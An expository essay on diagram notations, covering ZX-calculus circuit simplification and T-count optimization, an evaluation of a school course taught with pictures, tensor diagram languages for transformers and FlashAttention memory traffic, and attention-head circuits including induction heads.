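The ZX-calculus, which Bob Coecke and Ross Duncan introduced in 2008, is both a tensor network and a string diagram language. It describes qubits, the two-state systems that quantum computers use in place of bits. Its diagrams consist of wires and two kinds of node, called spiders because they can have any number of legs.

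A green spider, or Z-spider, is a tensor whose legs all have size two. Its entry is 1 if every index is 0, $e^{i\alpha}$ if every index is 1, and 0 otherwise, where the angle $\alpha$ is called the phase. A green spider with three legs and a phase of zero is the junction that Taylor uses for entry-by-entry products. A red spider, or X-spider, is the same tensor in a different basis. When its phase is zero, its entry is, up to a constant factor, 1 if an even number of its indices are 1, and 0 otherwise.

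Spiders of the same color fuse when they share a leg. For two green spiders with phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the shared leg forces all the remaining legs to agree. If they are all 0 the entry is 1, and if they are all 1 it is

$$e^{i\alpha} \cdot e^{i\beta} = e^{i(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The result is a single green spider with phase $\alpha+\beta$. A second rule applies when a green spider and a red one share two legs. The green spider forces both legs to carry the same value, so together they add 0 or 2 to the red spider's total. Neither affects whether the total is even, so we can delete both legs.

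These two rules are enough to simplify a small circuit. A CNOT gate acts on two qubits and flips the second if the first is 1. Its diagram has a green spider on the first wire and a red spider on the second, with a line between them. Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues (2025), in *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics*, use the rules to reduce a circuit of three CNOT gates to one. Here is a circuit for which this works:

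1. Take three qubits. Apply a CNOT from the first to the second, another from the first to the third, and another from the first to the second.
2. The first wire now has three green spiders in a row, which fuse into one. The second wire has two red spiders, which also fuse.
3. The green spider and the red spider on the second wire share two legs. Delete them.
4. The red spider on the second wire has only two legs left and no phase, so it is a plain wire. What remains is a single CNOT from the first qubit to the third.

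We can check this by starting with the values (1, 0, 0). The three gates give (1, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1), then (1, 0, 1), and the single gate also gives (1, 0, 1). A full check with matrices means multiplying three 8-by-8 matrices.

### Soundness and completeness

A set of rules is sound if no rule changes the matrix that a diagram represents. It is complete if, whenever two diagrams represent the same matrix, the rules can turn one into the other. Proving soundness takes one calculation per rule, like those above. Completeness is much harder to prove because it concerns every true equation between diagrams.

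Amar Hadzihasanovic, Kang Feng Ng and Quanlong Wang proved in 2018 that the ZX-calculus has a complete set of rules for qubits. *Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism* (Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues, 2025) reports that Emmanuel Jeandel, Simon Perdrix and Renaud Vilmart later reduced the number of rules to eight, and that others have since extended completeness to quantum systems with any finite number of basic states. Completeness depends on which rules are included. *Optimal compilation of parametrised quantum circuits* (van de Wetering, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard list that is complete when every phase is a multiple of 90 degrees but cannot prove every true equation between diagrams with other phases.

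Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but finding it can be very hard. Deciding whether two quantum circuits are equal is QMA-hard, so even a quantum computer probably can't do it efficiently in general.

Spiders can represent any linear map between qubits, so a ZX-diagram contains the whole matrix, encoded as connections and phases. A diagram of GPT-2 leaves out the trained parameters, so redrawing it can show only that two ways of organizing the computation give the same result. The ZX rules also preserve a function exactly, whereas people who study trained networks usually want to leave out the parts that make little difference.

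### Cheaper quantum circuits

Quantum computers need error correction, which takes far more resources for some gates than for others. Clifford gates, which include CNOT and any phase that is a multiple of 90 degrees, need relatively few. They are not enough for general computation, so designers usually add the T gate, which applies a phase of 45 degrees and typically takes at least ten times the resources. Designers therefore try to reduce the number of T gates, known as the T-count.

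In the ZX-calculus, a T gate is a green spider with two legs and a phase of 45 degrees. Suppose one wire has a T gate, then the green end of a CNOT, then another T gate. All three spiders fuse into one with a phase of 90 degrees, which is easy to implement without T gates, so the T-count falls from 2 to 0. In a real circuit, T gates that could combine are often far apart, with gates between them that block simple fusion.

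Kissinger and van de Wetering (2019), in *Reducing T-count with the ZX-calculus*, found a way around many of these obstacles. Their program turns a circuit into a ZX-diagram and splits each hard-to-implement phase off onto a small attachment, so that it can move through the diagram as the rest simplifies and combine with other phases it meets. Turning the simplified diagram back into a circuit often produced more gates than the original. The program therefore uses the diagram only to find which phases can combine, then moves one phase onto the other in the original circuit, leaving all the other gates in place.

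On 36 standard test circuits, the program matched or beat the best earlier T-count for 26, including 6 where it beat it. Most runs took a few seconds on a laptop. It did worst on circuits for multiplication in finite fields, which suit an algebraic method called TODD. Running TODD after the ZX program beat the best earlier T-count for 20 circuits.

The same rules can check the results. For every test circuit, Kissinger and van de Wetering joined the original to the reverse of the optimized version and had the program simplify the combined circuit. Each one reduced to plain wires, which proves the original and optimized circuits equal. They also tested optimized circuits published by another group. All but one passed, and a separate tool then showed that the remaining circuit was wrong.

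A few days after the first version of the paper appeared, Zhang and Chen reported nearly identical T-counts from a method that uses Pauli rotations and no ZX-diagrams, so ordinary algebra was enough to get such counts. Van de Wetering and colleagues did, however, use the ZX-calculus to prove that the 2019 method is optimal for a related problem, in which the non-Clifford phases are unknown parameters that each appear only once. The theorem allows the new parameters to depend on the old ones only in restricted ways, and it does not extend to T-counts.

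ZX methods continued to develop. de Beaudrap and Bian (2019), in *Techniques to Reduce π/4-Parity-Phase Circuits, Motivated by the ZX Calculus*, reported T-counts that were comparable to or better than the best then available for a number of circuits. But the lowest counts now come from algebraic methods that treat the problem as tensor decomposition. They describe a circuit with a table $P$ of zeros and ones, which has a row for each qubit and a column for each T gate. A column marks the qubits whose sum, odd or even, determines whether the gate applies its phase. The table gives a tensor with three legs:

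$$S_{abc} = \sum_j P_{aj} P_{bj} P_{cj} \pmod 2$$

Two tables with the same $S$ describe the same operation, apart from gates that don't add to the T-count. Each column contributes one outer product to $S$, so minimizing the T-count means writing $S$ as a sum of as few outer products as possible.

This works directly only if no Hadamard gates, which switch between the green and red bases, come between the T gates. In *Lower T-count with faster algorithms*, Vandaele (2024) explains that designers can remove each such Hadamard gate by adding one qubit. Vandaele also produced a much faster version of TODD. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization*, Fisher, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026) had language models write and revise programs that guide this algorithm's choices, with a separate check that $S$ stays the same. The table compares some of their T-counts with those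 of Kissinger and van de Wetering.

| Circuit | Original | Best before ZX | ZX, 2019 | ZX with TODD, 2019 | Algebraic search, 2026 | Qubits in 2019 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 399 | 213 | 173 | 167 | 117 | 24 and 61 |
| Ham15 (medium) | 574 | 230 | 212 | 212 | 135 | 17 and 71 |
| Mod 5-4 | 28 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 and 5 |
| Multiplication in GF(2⁸) | 448 | 216 | 264 | 214 | 123 | 24 and 24 |

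The adder and Ham15 rows are not fair comparisons because the newer circuits use many more qubits. The multiplication row is fairer because the number of qubits is the same, although the 2026 search started from a better circuit. For multiplication, the algebraic method needs fewer than half as many T gates as the ZX program alone.

Some recent work also changes how gates are counted. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024) reports that *AlphaTensor-Quantum*, a reinforcement learning system, reduced the 8-bit adder to 94 T gates, but this counts each Toffoli gate (a CNOT with two controlling qubits) as only two T gates. Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2026), in *Tensor Decomposition for Non-Clifford Gate Minimization*, minimize Toffoli gates directly. They improved on the best earlier automated count for 7 of 25 circuits, mostly in under a minute on one processor. The ZX program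 remains a common point of comparison. *Reusability Report* (2025), which retested *AlphaTensor-Quantum*, used the ZX program together with TODD as the baseline.

The ZX-calculus provides the strongest case for proving, one of the four kinds of help, and its proofs led to real reductions in computation. It benefited from nodes with simple, known contents and from having a single number to reduce, and a trained transformer has neither advantage.

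### Do diagrams help people reason?

A program can apply the ZX rules without a picture. Whether pictures help people is a question for psychology. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon gave an influential answer in their 1987 paper, *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They took problems about pulleys and geometry, presented each as a diagram and as a list of sentences with the same information, and analyzed the steps needed to solve it from each version.

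To find what is attached to a particular rope, someone working from a list has to search for every sentence that mentions the rope and match the labels. A diagram shows those things next to the rope, which removes much of the search. Larkin and Simon concluded that two descriptions can contain the same information and still require very different amounts of work. Taylor's ladder is easier to read than its einsum call for the same reason.

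Their argument rests on analyzing the steps, not on timing readers. The "sometimes" in the title matters because a diagram helps only people who know what to look for in it. The advantage should also shrink as a drawing fills with long, crossing lines, since related things are then no longer close together.

The most direct evidence about diagrams like these comes from a course that taught quantum theory to British school students in the summer of 2023. Dündar-Coecke and colleagues received 734 applications and randomly selected 75 students from those who met the requirements. After some dropouts and replacements, 54 students aged 16 to 18 completed the course. They were taught online for eight weeks using the ZX-calculus, without matrices or complex numbers, and then had three weeks for a take-home exam. Most of the exam came from past Oxford postgraduate exams, with small changes to the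 wording and notation. One question asked students to show that a three-qubit circuit does nothing.

In the headline result, 82 percent passed and 48 percent earned a distinction, a mark of 70 or more. These figures leave out students who failed two easy "canary" questions, which mainly asked them to reproduce definitions from the course. The exam's rules required correct answers to these questions to pass, so counting those students as failures would make more sense than dropping them. On the raw marks, 36 of the 54 students passed (67 percent) and 20 earned a distinction (37 percent). The average mark was 57.9, with a very wide spread.

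These are still impressive marks for teenagers on postgraduate questions, but the study had no control group learning the same material with matrices, and nobody took a version of the exam before the course. So we can't tell how much of the result came from the diagrams and how much from motivated volunteers, small tutorials and good teaching. Dündar-Coecke and colleagues also suggest that the method can work without the usual mathematical skills, because exam marks did not correlate significantly with school grades. But the correlation with mathematics grades was 0.27 among 37 students, a sample too small to rule out a real connection.

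The people who ran the study also promote the method, and many of them worked at Quantinuum, the quantum computing company that paid for the study. The two main markers, Coecke and Kissinger, helped develop the method and wrote a textbook on it. Coecke gave significantly higher marks than Kissinger. Coecke and colleagues present the results as a reason to bring the approach into more schools.

*Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) describes plans for a stronger test, with a set of tasks for both school students and Oxford postgraduates. It also recalls an earlier prediction that students using pictures could outperform teachers using standard methods. The 2023 course tested only the school students. Even a successful comparison would carry over only partly to transformers, because much of the benefit for these students was that they did not have to learn matrices first, and people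 who study transformers already know how to multiply matrices.

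## Two meanings of parallel wires, and diagram languages for deep learning

Parallel wires have different meanings in a tensor network and in a flowchart of a program. Diagramming a transformer requires both meanings, so researchers who wanted exact diagrams of whole models had to change the physicists' notation.

### Pairs and products

Suppose one wire carries a vector of 3 numbers and the wire below it carries a vector of 4. In a program, the two wires carry a pair of vectors, which takes 3 + 4 = 7 numbers to store. The space of all such pairs is called the direct sum. In a tensor network, the two wires are legs of a single tensor with an entry for every combination of index values, so it has 3 × 4 = 12 entries. These tensors make up the tensor product of the two spaces. Most of them are not outer products of a 3-vector and a 4-vector, just as most states of two spins are entangled.

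A program can use a vector twice or ignore it. A tensor network has no general way to do either. The nearest thing it has to a copying operation is the delta tensor with three legs, which is Taylor's junction for entry-by-entry products and also the green spider with a phase of zero. With one leg as input and two as outputs, it copies the basis vectors $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$, sending $e_1$ to $e_1 \otimes e_1$ and $e_2$ to $e_2 \otimes e_2$. But contraction is linear, so the sum $e_1 + e_2$ goes to

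$$e_1 \otimes e_1 + e_2 \otimes e_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

whereas two copies of the sum would be

$$(e_1 + e_2) \otimes (e_1 + e_2) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

No other tensor maps every vector $x$ to $x \otimes x$ either. Doubling the input of a contraction doubles its output, but doubling $x$ multiplies $x \otimes x$ by four. To use a vector twice in a tensor network, we have to draw it twice, along with everything used to compute it.

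Wang-Maścianica and Khatri trace the conflict to a theorem that Thomas Fox proved in 1976. Suppose we can copy or discard the contents of any wire, and that copying a box's output always gives the same result as copying its input and running the box on each copy. Ordinary functions behave this way. If a box squares its input, 3 becomes (9, 9) in either order. Fox's theorem implies that parallel wires in such a notation must stand for pairs. So a notation in which parallel wires stand for the tensor product can't also let us copy everything in this way.

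GPT-2 shows why the distinction matters. For a full-length text, the residual stream is an array of 1,024 positions by 768 features, so the sizes of its axes multiply. The queries, keys and values of one head are three separate arrays of 1,024 by 64, so their sizes add, giving 196,608 numbers in total. If we treated them as legs of one tensor, that tensor would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Every attention layer also copies the residual stream, since each head reads it three times while another copy continues past the layer.

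### Notations that show both

One text-based response is named tensor notation, by David Chiang, Alexander Rush and Boaz Barak, which gives each axis a name so that readers can tell which axis an operation applies to. For an array with two identical rows, (2, 0) and (2, 0), softmax along the rows gives 0.88 and 0.12 in each row, but softmax down the columns gives 0.5 everywhere. In *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, Abbott and Zardini (2026) grant that the notation is clearer but object that it adds no tools for mathematical analysis. That seems too harsh now that Yang and Shan have used named tensors to formalize einsum and checked rules for rewriting it.

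In *Neural Circuit Diagrams* (2024), Vincent Abbott set out to show the axes of each array and the free arrangement of separate arrays together. *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (Abbott and Zardini, 2024) uses a solid line for each axis and a dashed line between arrays, so queries, keys and values appear as three groups of solid lines separated by dashed lines. If a solid line runs over a box without entering it, the operation in the box repeats for every position along that axis. A reader can therefore see which axis a softmax acts on.

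The 2026 work gives these drawings an exact algebra and two software packages, one for building models in Python and one for drawing them. As a check, Abbott and Zardini compiled the algebraic description of an eight-head attention layer into PyTorch. With the same weights, it returned exactly the same numbers as a version they had coded by hand. They also drew all of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, as nested blocks that expand to show more detail. Their description repeats the main block 27 times, but DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. The algebra ensures that the parts fit together, though it doesn't ensure that they match the real model.

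The algebra also handles randomness. Even in programs, copying the result of a random step is different from running the step twice. For example, rolling one die and copying the result gives two equal numbers, while rolling two dice usually gives different ones. The same applies to dropout, a training method that sets random entries to zero, so the rules forbid moving a repetition from one side of a dropout box to the other.

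Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Anatomy of Attention*, draw a dashed container around any process that repeats in parallel. Their main innovation is a second kind of move, which relates models that are not equal. They treat a learned box as a placeholder for any function, so a redrawing may replace it with something more specific, including a small network with learned boxes of its own. They use such moves to get from a 2010s attention mechanism for translation to the transformer's, and from there to a family tree of variants. But a replacement only shows that one design is a special case of another. Two of the four researchers, Wang-Maścianica and Khatri, later compared the rival notations and marked this one as having no rewriting rules for proofs.

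One of their derivations does prove an equality. Linear attention replaces the exponential of each query-key score with a product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$ for some function $\phi$. The head's output is then, up to normalization, a product of three matrices, $\phi(Q)\,\phi(K)^{\top} V$, and we can choose which pair to multiply first. For 1,024 positions and vectors of length 64, starting from the left takes about 134 million multiplications and starting from the right takes about 8.4 million. The drawing makes the order with fewer multiplications easy to see, because no wire in it carries a positions-by-positions array. The reduction itself comes from the associativity of matrix multiplication. Other researchers had already published linear attention in 2020.

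Two more systems stay closer to Penrose's notation. Thomas Ahle's tensorgrad (2024) is a program that simplifies tensor diagrams symbolically, takes their derivatives and turns the result into PyTorch code. Barbiero adds a direction to the diagrams, with the input in gray on the left, because, unlike a contraction, an activation function can't run backwards. To copy a tensor, Barbiero splits all its legs at once. A fork in an ordinary tensor network is a delta tensor, which doesn't copy the tensor, so readers have to know which kind of fork a diagram uses.

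### Tubes and the sliding rule

*Graphical einops* has the most developed proof system among these notations. It is named after einops, a Python library for rearranging arrays, which programmers use to swap axes, merge two axes into one, repeat an array or join arrays together. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri wanted to prove that two sequences of these operations give the same result.

In their diagrams, a wire carries one number, and parallel wires form a direct sum. To avoid drawing 768 wires, they draw one wire inside a tube labeled 768. Arrays with more axes need nested tubes, so GPT-2's residual stream is a wire inside a tube labeled 768, which is inside a tube labeled 1,024. Data flows along the wires from left to right, as in a program. The upper edges of the tubes alone form the tensor network drawing of the same axes, so one picture contains both meanings of parallel lines.

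Rearranging an array changes where its numbers are without changing their values. We can describe any rearrangement by listing, for each output cell, the input cell it reads from. If the input is $(a, b, c)$ and the three output cells read from cells 1, 1 and 2, the output is $(a, a, b)$. This copies $a$, moves $b$ and discards $c$. Swapping, copying and discarding are enough to build every such list.

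The main rule of the system is that a function acting on each entry separately can slide past any rearrangement. Take the input (3, 4, 5), the same reading list and a box that squares each entry:

- Rearranging first gives (3, 3, 4), and squaring then gives (9, 9, 16).
- Squaring first gives (9, 16, 25), and rearranging then gives (9, 9, 16).

To slide past padding, which fills empty cells with a fixed value, a function must also leave that value unchanged. Squaring can slide past zero padding, but adding 1 can't, because it would turn the zeros into ones.

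Abbott and Zardini use a similar rule to explain why convolution, the standard operation in image networks, treats every location alike. The output at position $i$ depends on the inputs at positions $i + k$ for small values of $k$. Shifting everything by $t$ preserves this pattern because $(i + t) + k = (i + k) + t$. In the diagram, the shift slides from one side of the convolution to the other.

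Softmax and sums mix several entries, so the sliding rule doesn't apply to them. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri therefore declare extra rules: reordering the inputs of a softmax reorders its outputs in the same way, and reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the result. These rules are enough for two short proofs about attention without a mask.

The first proof is that reordering the queries reorders the outputs in the same way, a property called equivariance. The head handles each query separately, so the reordering slides straight through. The second is that reordering the keys and values together has no effect:

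1. Reordering the keys reorders the scores for each query.
2. The reordering passes through softmax to the weights.
3. The weights and values are now in the same new order, so each weight still multiplies the value it belongs to.
4. The sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

For example, scores of 2 and 0 with values of 10 and 20 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and an output of about 11.2. Swapping both the scores and the values gives 11.2 again. Without a mask or any information about position, attention therefore treats the earlier text as an unordered collection of tokens.

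Wang-Maścianica and Khatri chose these two facts to calibrate the method because researchers already knew them. Each proof is also a few lines long in index notation.

For part of the system, a fixed procedure can decide whether two diagrams are equal. It moves all the entry-by-entry functions to the outside, combines each diagram's remaining rearrangements into a single list of the entries to read, in order, and compares the two lists. For example, writing out an array with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) row by row gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, but swapping its axes first gives 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so the two programs are different. Such mistakes are common and hard to spot, because both results have the same shape. A program that runs the check automatically is still in development.

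This guarantee does not cover softmax or reductions, which combine many numbers into one. Even matrix multiplication is not covered, because every contraction contains a sum. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri add that the procedure still works with any finite set of declared rules. This is too strong as a general claim, since mathematicians have known since the 1940s that for some finite sets of rewriting rules no procedure can decide equality.

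### Turning a mask into preprocessing

The main theorem in *Graphical einops* concerns masks, which hide some positions from each query. Language models such as GPT-2 use a causal mask, which hides all later tokens. The theorem states that masked attention equals ordinary attention on data prepared separately for each query. For the text a, b, c, the first query gets the list [a], the second gets [a, b] and the third gets [a, b, c], and nothing needs hiding. If $\mu(i)$ is the set of positions visible to query $i$, the output is

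$$h_i = \sum_{j \in \mu(i)} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{\ell \in \mu(i)} \exp(q_i \cdot k_\ell / \sqrt{d})}\, v_j$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values and $d$ is their length.

A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a query has scores of 2, 0 and 5, and the mask hides the third position. In practice, the model replaces the 5 with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the weights are 0.88, 0.12 and 0. The third position then adds nothing to the average, so leaving it out from the start gives the same result. The full proof is a chain of eleven diagrams that moves padding through the layer one operation at a time. The padding changes from minus infinity to zero at the softmax, and the zeros drop out at the sum.

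The equality is not very surprising given the formula. The theorem is more useful for bringing together three tricks that engineers had found independently. The first, packing, puts short documents in a single long sequence and uses a mask to keep them apart. If four documents of equal length share a sequence, only a quarter of the query-key pairs are visible, so treating the documents separately could make attention up to four times as fast. The other two tricks are reusing the work for a prompt that several continuations share and limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens.

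Wang-Maścianica and Khatri tested the predictions on an Apple M4 Max chip with artificial data. Packing made attention up to 9.25 times as fast, compared with a predicted 10.06, and windowed attention reached 73 to 95 percent of its theoretical gain. The researchers don't claim to have invented any of these methods. The tests confirm that the theorem accounts for most of the known savings, but they don't show that the diagrams produced new ones.

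### Counting memory traffic

*FlashAttention on a Napkin* uses diagrams to calculate how much data attention moves between levels of memory, which the ordinary formula for attention leaves out. A graphics processor has a large, slow memory and a much smaller, fast one next to the units that do the arithmetic. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes attention in small blocks that fit in the fast memory. It gives the same result as the standard method and can be around six times as fast.

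Abbott and Zardini color each array in their drawings by the memory that holds it. Every change of color marks a transfer between memories, and multiplying the sizes of the lines that change color gives the number of values moved. Adding labels for the block sizes then turns the drawing into a formula.

Take the product of an $a \times b$ matrix and a $b \times c$ matrix, with room for $M$ values in fast memory. The processor computes the result in square tiles of side $g$. Each tile needs $gb$ values from each matrix, and there are $ac/g^2$ tiles, so the inputs take $2abc/g$ transfers. The largest tile that fits has $g = \sqrt{M}$. Adding the $ac$ values of the result gives

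$$H = \frac{2abc}{\sqrt{M}} + ac$$

For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and $M = 16{,}384$, this comes to about 1.09 billion values. A common estimate assumes unlimited fast memory and counts each matrix once, which gives 50 million.

Attention is harder to split up because softmax needs the total over all the scores. But the head can keep running sums. With the earlier scores of 2 and 0 and values of 10 and 20, it first stores $10e^2$ and $e^2$. After the second position, it has $10e^2 + 20$ and $e^2 + 1$, and dividing the first by the second gives 11.2, as before. Real implementations also rescale the sums as they go, to keep the exponentials from growing too large. Abbott and Zardini prove that if an operation can run in pieces like this, so can certain larger operations that contain it. From this they derive the basic form of FlashAttention. For one head with $n$ positions and vectors of length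 $d$, the traffic is

$$H = 2nd + \frac{4n^2d^2}{M}$$

With GPT-2's 1,024 positions, 64-dimensional vectors and the same $M$, this is about 1.2 million values. Writing out the full table of scores and reading it back for each step would take about 4.5 million.

The formulas also predict the effect of storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Each value then takes half the space, so twice as many fit in the fast memory. For attention, the two effects together can cut the traffic to a quarter. For large matrix products, where the traffic depends on the square root of $M$, they cut it by a factor of about 2.83.

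Abbott and Zardini calculated these results and did not time a program of their own. For Nvidia's H100 chip, they derive an ideal speed of 1.32 quadrillion operations per second for their version of attention. FlashAttention-3 had already reached 1.2 quadrillion in practice, though the comparison is loose because the two versions store some numbers at different precisions. Their diagrams also can't yet describe one of the tricks that FlashAttention-3 uses to save memory. They explain FlashAttention-3's speed by assuming that softmax takes 66 percent longer than its ideal time. Under that assumption, FlashAttention-3 should reach 75 percent of the chip's maximum with 16-bit numbers and 60 percent with 8-bit numbers. Both figures match the published measurements, but Abbott and Zardini chose the 66 percent after seeing the results.

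Dao and colleagues found FlashAttention without these diagrams, but making full use of the H100 took three versions over three years. Abbott and Zardini believe a systematic method could be much faster, and they report that it has since produced new low-level algorithms for variants of attention. So far, diagrams of neural networks have more practical promise for computing than for the other three kinds of help.

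### True for any weights

The equivariance proofs, the mask theorem and the traffic formulas hold for any weights, just as a diagram of GPT-2 looks the same before and after training. Engineers want this generality, but it means we can't use the results to find out what a particular model has learned. Abbott and Zardini explicitly separate the "black-box" behavior of neural networks from the study of architectures. Taylor's diagrams of circuits in trained models are the main exception among these notations.

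Steerling-8B, a model designed for interpretability, includes a layer that expresses the residual stream in terms of concepts, some of which its developers defined in advance. Barbiero's 33 lines of code cover one attention head, one feed-forward layer and this concept layer. In the code, the model scores the concepts, keeps only the strongest and adds up their vectors. It then subtracts the total from the residual stream and adds it back. As written, these two steps cancel, so the concepts affect the output only if someone edits them in between. This is easy to check in such a short listing. But even for this model, neither the listing nor the drawing shows which concepts the model uses for a given sentence, or whether they mean what their labels suggest.

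Facts about an architecture can still rule out some explanations of a trained model. A single unmasked head with no information about position can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" by the order of the keys, whatever its weights are. If a model does distinguish them, an explanation has to include how the model gets information about position.

To test whether the structure of attention affects performance, Khatri and colleagues listed every mechanism they could build from at most five standard components and used their rewriting rules to remove redundant ones, which left 14. They trained small language models with each mechanism on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The models had one to five layers, with four heads in each. All 14 mechanisms performed about equally well. The gap between the best and the worst was smaller than the differences from adjusting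 a single model's training settings.

Khatri and colleagues suggest that popular explanations of why transformers work may put too much weight on the exact form of attention, and that any expressive way of moving information between tokens might do. Their experiment is too small to settle this for large models, and models that perform similarly may not have learned similar procedures. The experiment does suggest that an architecture diagram is a poor guide to how well a model will perform, let alone how it works inside.

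None of this work tests its claims about readability on readers. *Neural Circuit Diagrams* promises clearer communication and faster progress. Its evidence is a range of drawn architectures, a notebook that implements them and an analysis of how networks are trained. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri come closest to a comparison by printing the eleven diagrams of the mask proof next to eleven equivalent PyTorch functions. The diagrams are much shorter, but a reader first has to learn what the tubes mean and which moves the rules permit, while many people who work on transformers can already read the code. A fair test would be to plant a mistake in one step, give both versions to people with similar training and measure how often and how quickly they find it.

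## Attention heads as paths: composing circuits in diagrams

Tensor notation fits attention-only transformers best because they have no feed-forward layers, so nearly everything in them is a contraction. Elhage and colleagues trained one- and two-layer models of this kind and analyzed them by multiplying out their weights, leaving biases and normalization out of the equations. Removing the feed-forward layers is a drastic simplification, since they hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but it lets us trace a prediction back to the tokens it came from.

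### Two circuits in each head

The residual stream $x$ is a tensor with two legs, one for position and one for feature. A head does something to each. Its attention weights $P$ mix the positions, and its value and output matrices change the features. In a diagram, $P$ hangs on the position leg, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ sit in a row on the feature leg. Nothing joins the two legs, so we can move information between positions first or transform it first and get the same result:

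$$h(x) = (P \otimes W_{OV})\,x, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Here $\otimes$ means that the left factor acts on positions and the right factor on features. The product $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV circuit.

The QK circuit comes from the scores. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

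In the diagram, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ share an internal leg of size 64, and contracting it leaves a single matrix with two legs of size 768. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results that no longer appear in the description, and many different choices of the four matrices give the same two products.

$W_{OV}$ is the easiest form to interpret, but nobody would run a model with it. In GPT-2, it has six times as many entries as $W_V$ and $W_O$ together, so using it takes six times as much computation.

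Taylor's drawing of an attention layer also shows at a glance that $P$ is the only tensor on the position leg, so only attention can move information from one token to another.

### One layer: a direct path and twelve heads

A one-layer model embeds the tokens with a matrix $W_E$, adds the output of each head to the residual stream, and converts the result to scores with the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Written as a product, the middle factor is the identity plus a sum over heads. Multiplying out the product gives a sum of routes from input to output, which is the path expansion:

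$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h=1}^{12} P^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$$

This is exact as long as we take the attention weights as given.

The first term, the direct path, has no access to earlier tokens, so it can only learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms uses information from an earlier token to adjust the prediction.

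Multiplying in the embedding and unembedding turns both circuits into tables indexed by tokens. The matrix $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ gives an attention score for every pair of tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives how much attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for the largest values and found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

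"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes a class of mistakes that follows from the structure of an attention head's term. Suppose a head helps the model complete "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes attending to "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also boost "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". In a diagram of this term, the QK circuit connects the present token to "keep" and the OV circuit connects "keep" to the prediction, but no tensor joins the present token directly to the prediction. The diagram therefore shows that every such head has this limitation, though finding the phrases it affects requires the weights.

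### Two layers and three kinds of composition

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads receive the original embedding plus whatever the first layer's heads have added to it. A second-layer head uses its input in three places, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways:

- In query composition, the earlier head changes the query, and so changes what the later head searches for.
- In key composition, the earlier head changes the keys, and so changes which positions match the search.
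- In value composition, the earlier head changes the values, and so changes what the later head copies once it has found a position.

Value composition is the simplest of these. It contributes terms of the form

$$(P^{h_2} P^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E)$$

The pair behaves like one additional head, with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, if $h_1$ and $h_2$ both attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

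Query and key composition instead affect the attention scores. Expanding the score of a second-layer head gives terms in which an earlier head has moved information on the query side, the key side, both or neither. Elhage and colleagues needed a six-index tensor and products of the form $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$ to write these terms algebraically, and they concede that the terms are hard to reason about in the abstract. Because the softmax is applied to the scores, these terms do not simply add up in the final prediction as the virtual heads do.

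### The induction head

The induction head relies on key composition. Take the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The model should now predict "Lovelace", and it can do so in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lovelace" now also carries a record that the token before it was "Ada".
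2. In the second layer, the induction head at the last position searches for a position whose recorded previous token is "Ada". It finds "Lovelace" and copies it into the prediction.

A single layer can't do this, because the search in step 2 needs the records from step 1.

Taylor builds a toy version by choosing the simplest tensors that would work. The first-layer pattern is a matrix $S$, with $S_{jk} = 1$ if $k = j - 1$ and 0 otherwise. The matrix $M = W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ combines the QK circuit of the second head with the OV circuit of the first, and it should give a high score when two tokens match. The scores are then

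$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k,a,b} x_{ia}\, M_{ab}\, x_{kb}\, S_{jk} = x_i^{\top} M\, x_{j-1}$$

In the drawing, the four tensors $x$, $M$, $x$ and $S$ form a row, with the free index $i$ at one end and $j$ at the other. The match happens in the middle, and $S$ then shifts the result forward by one position.

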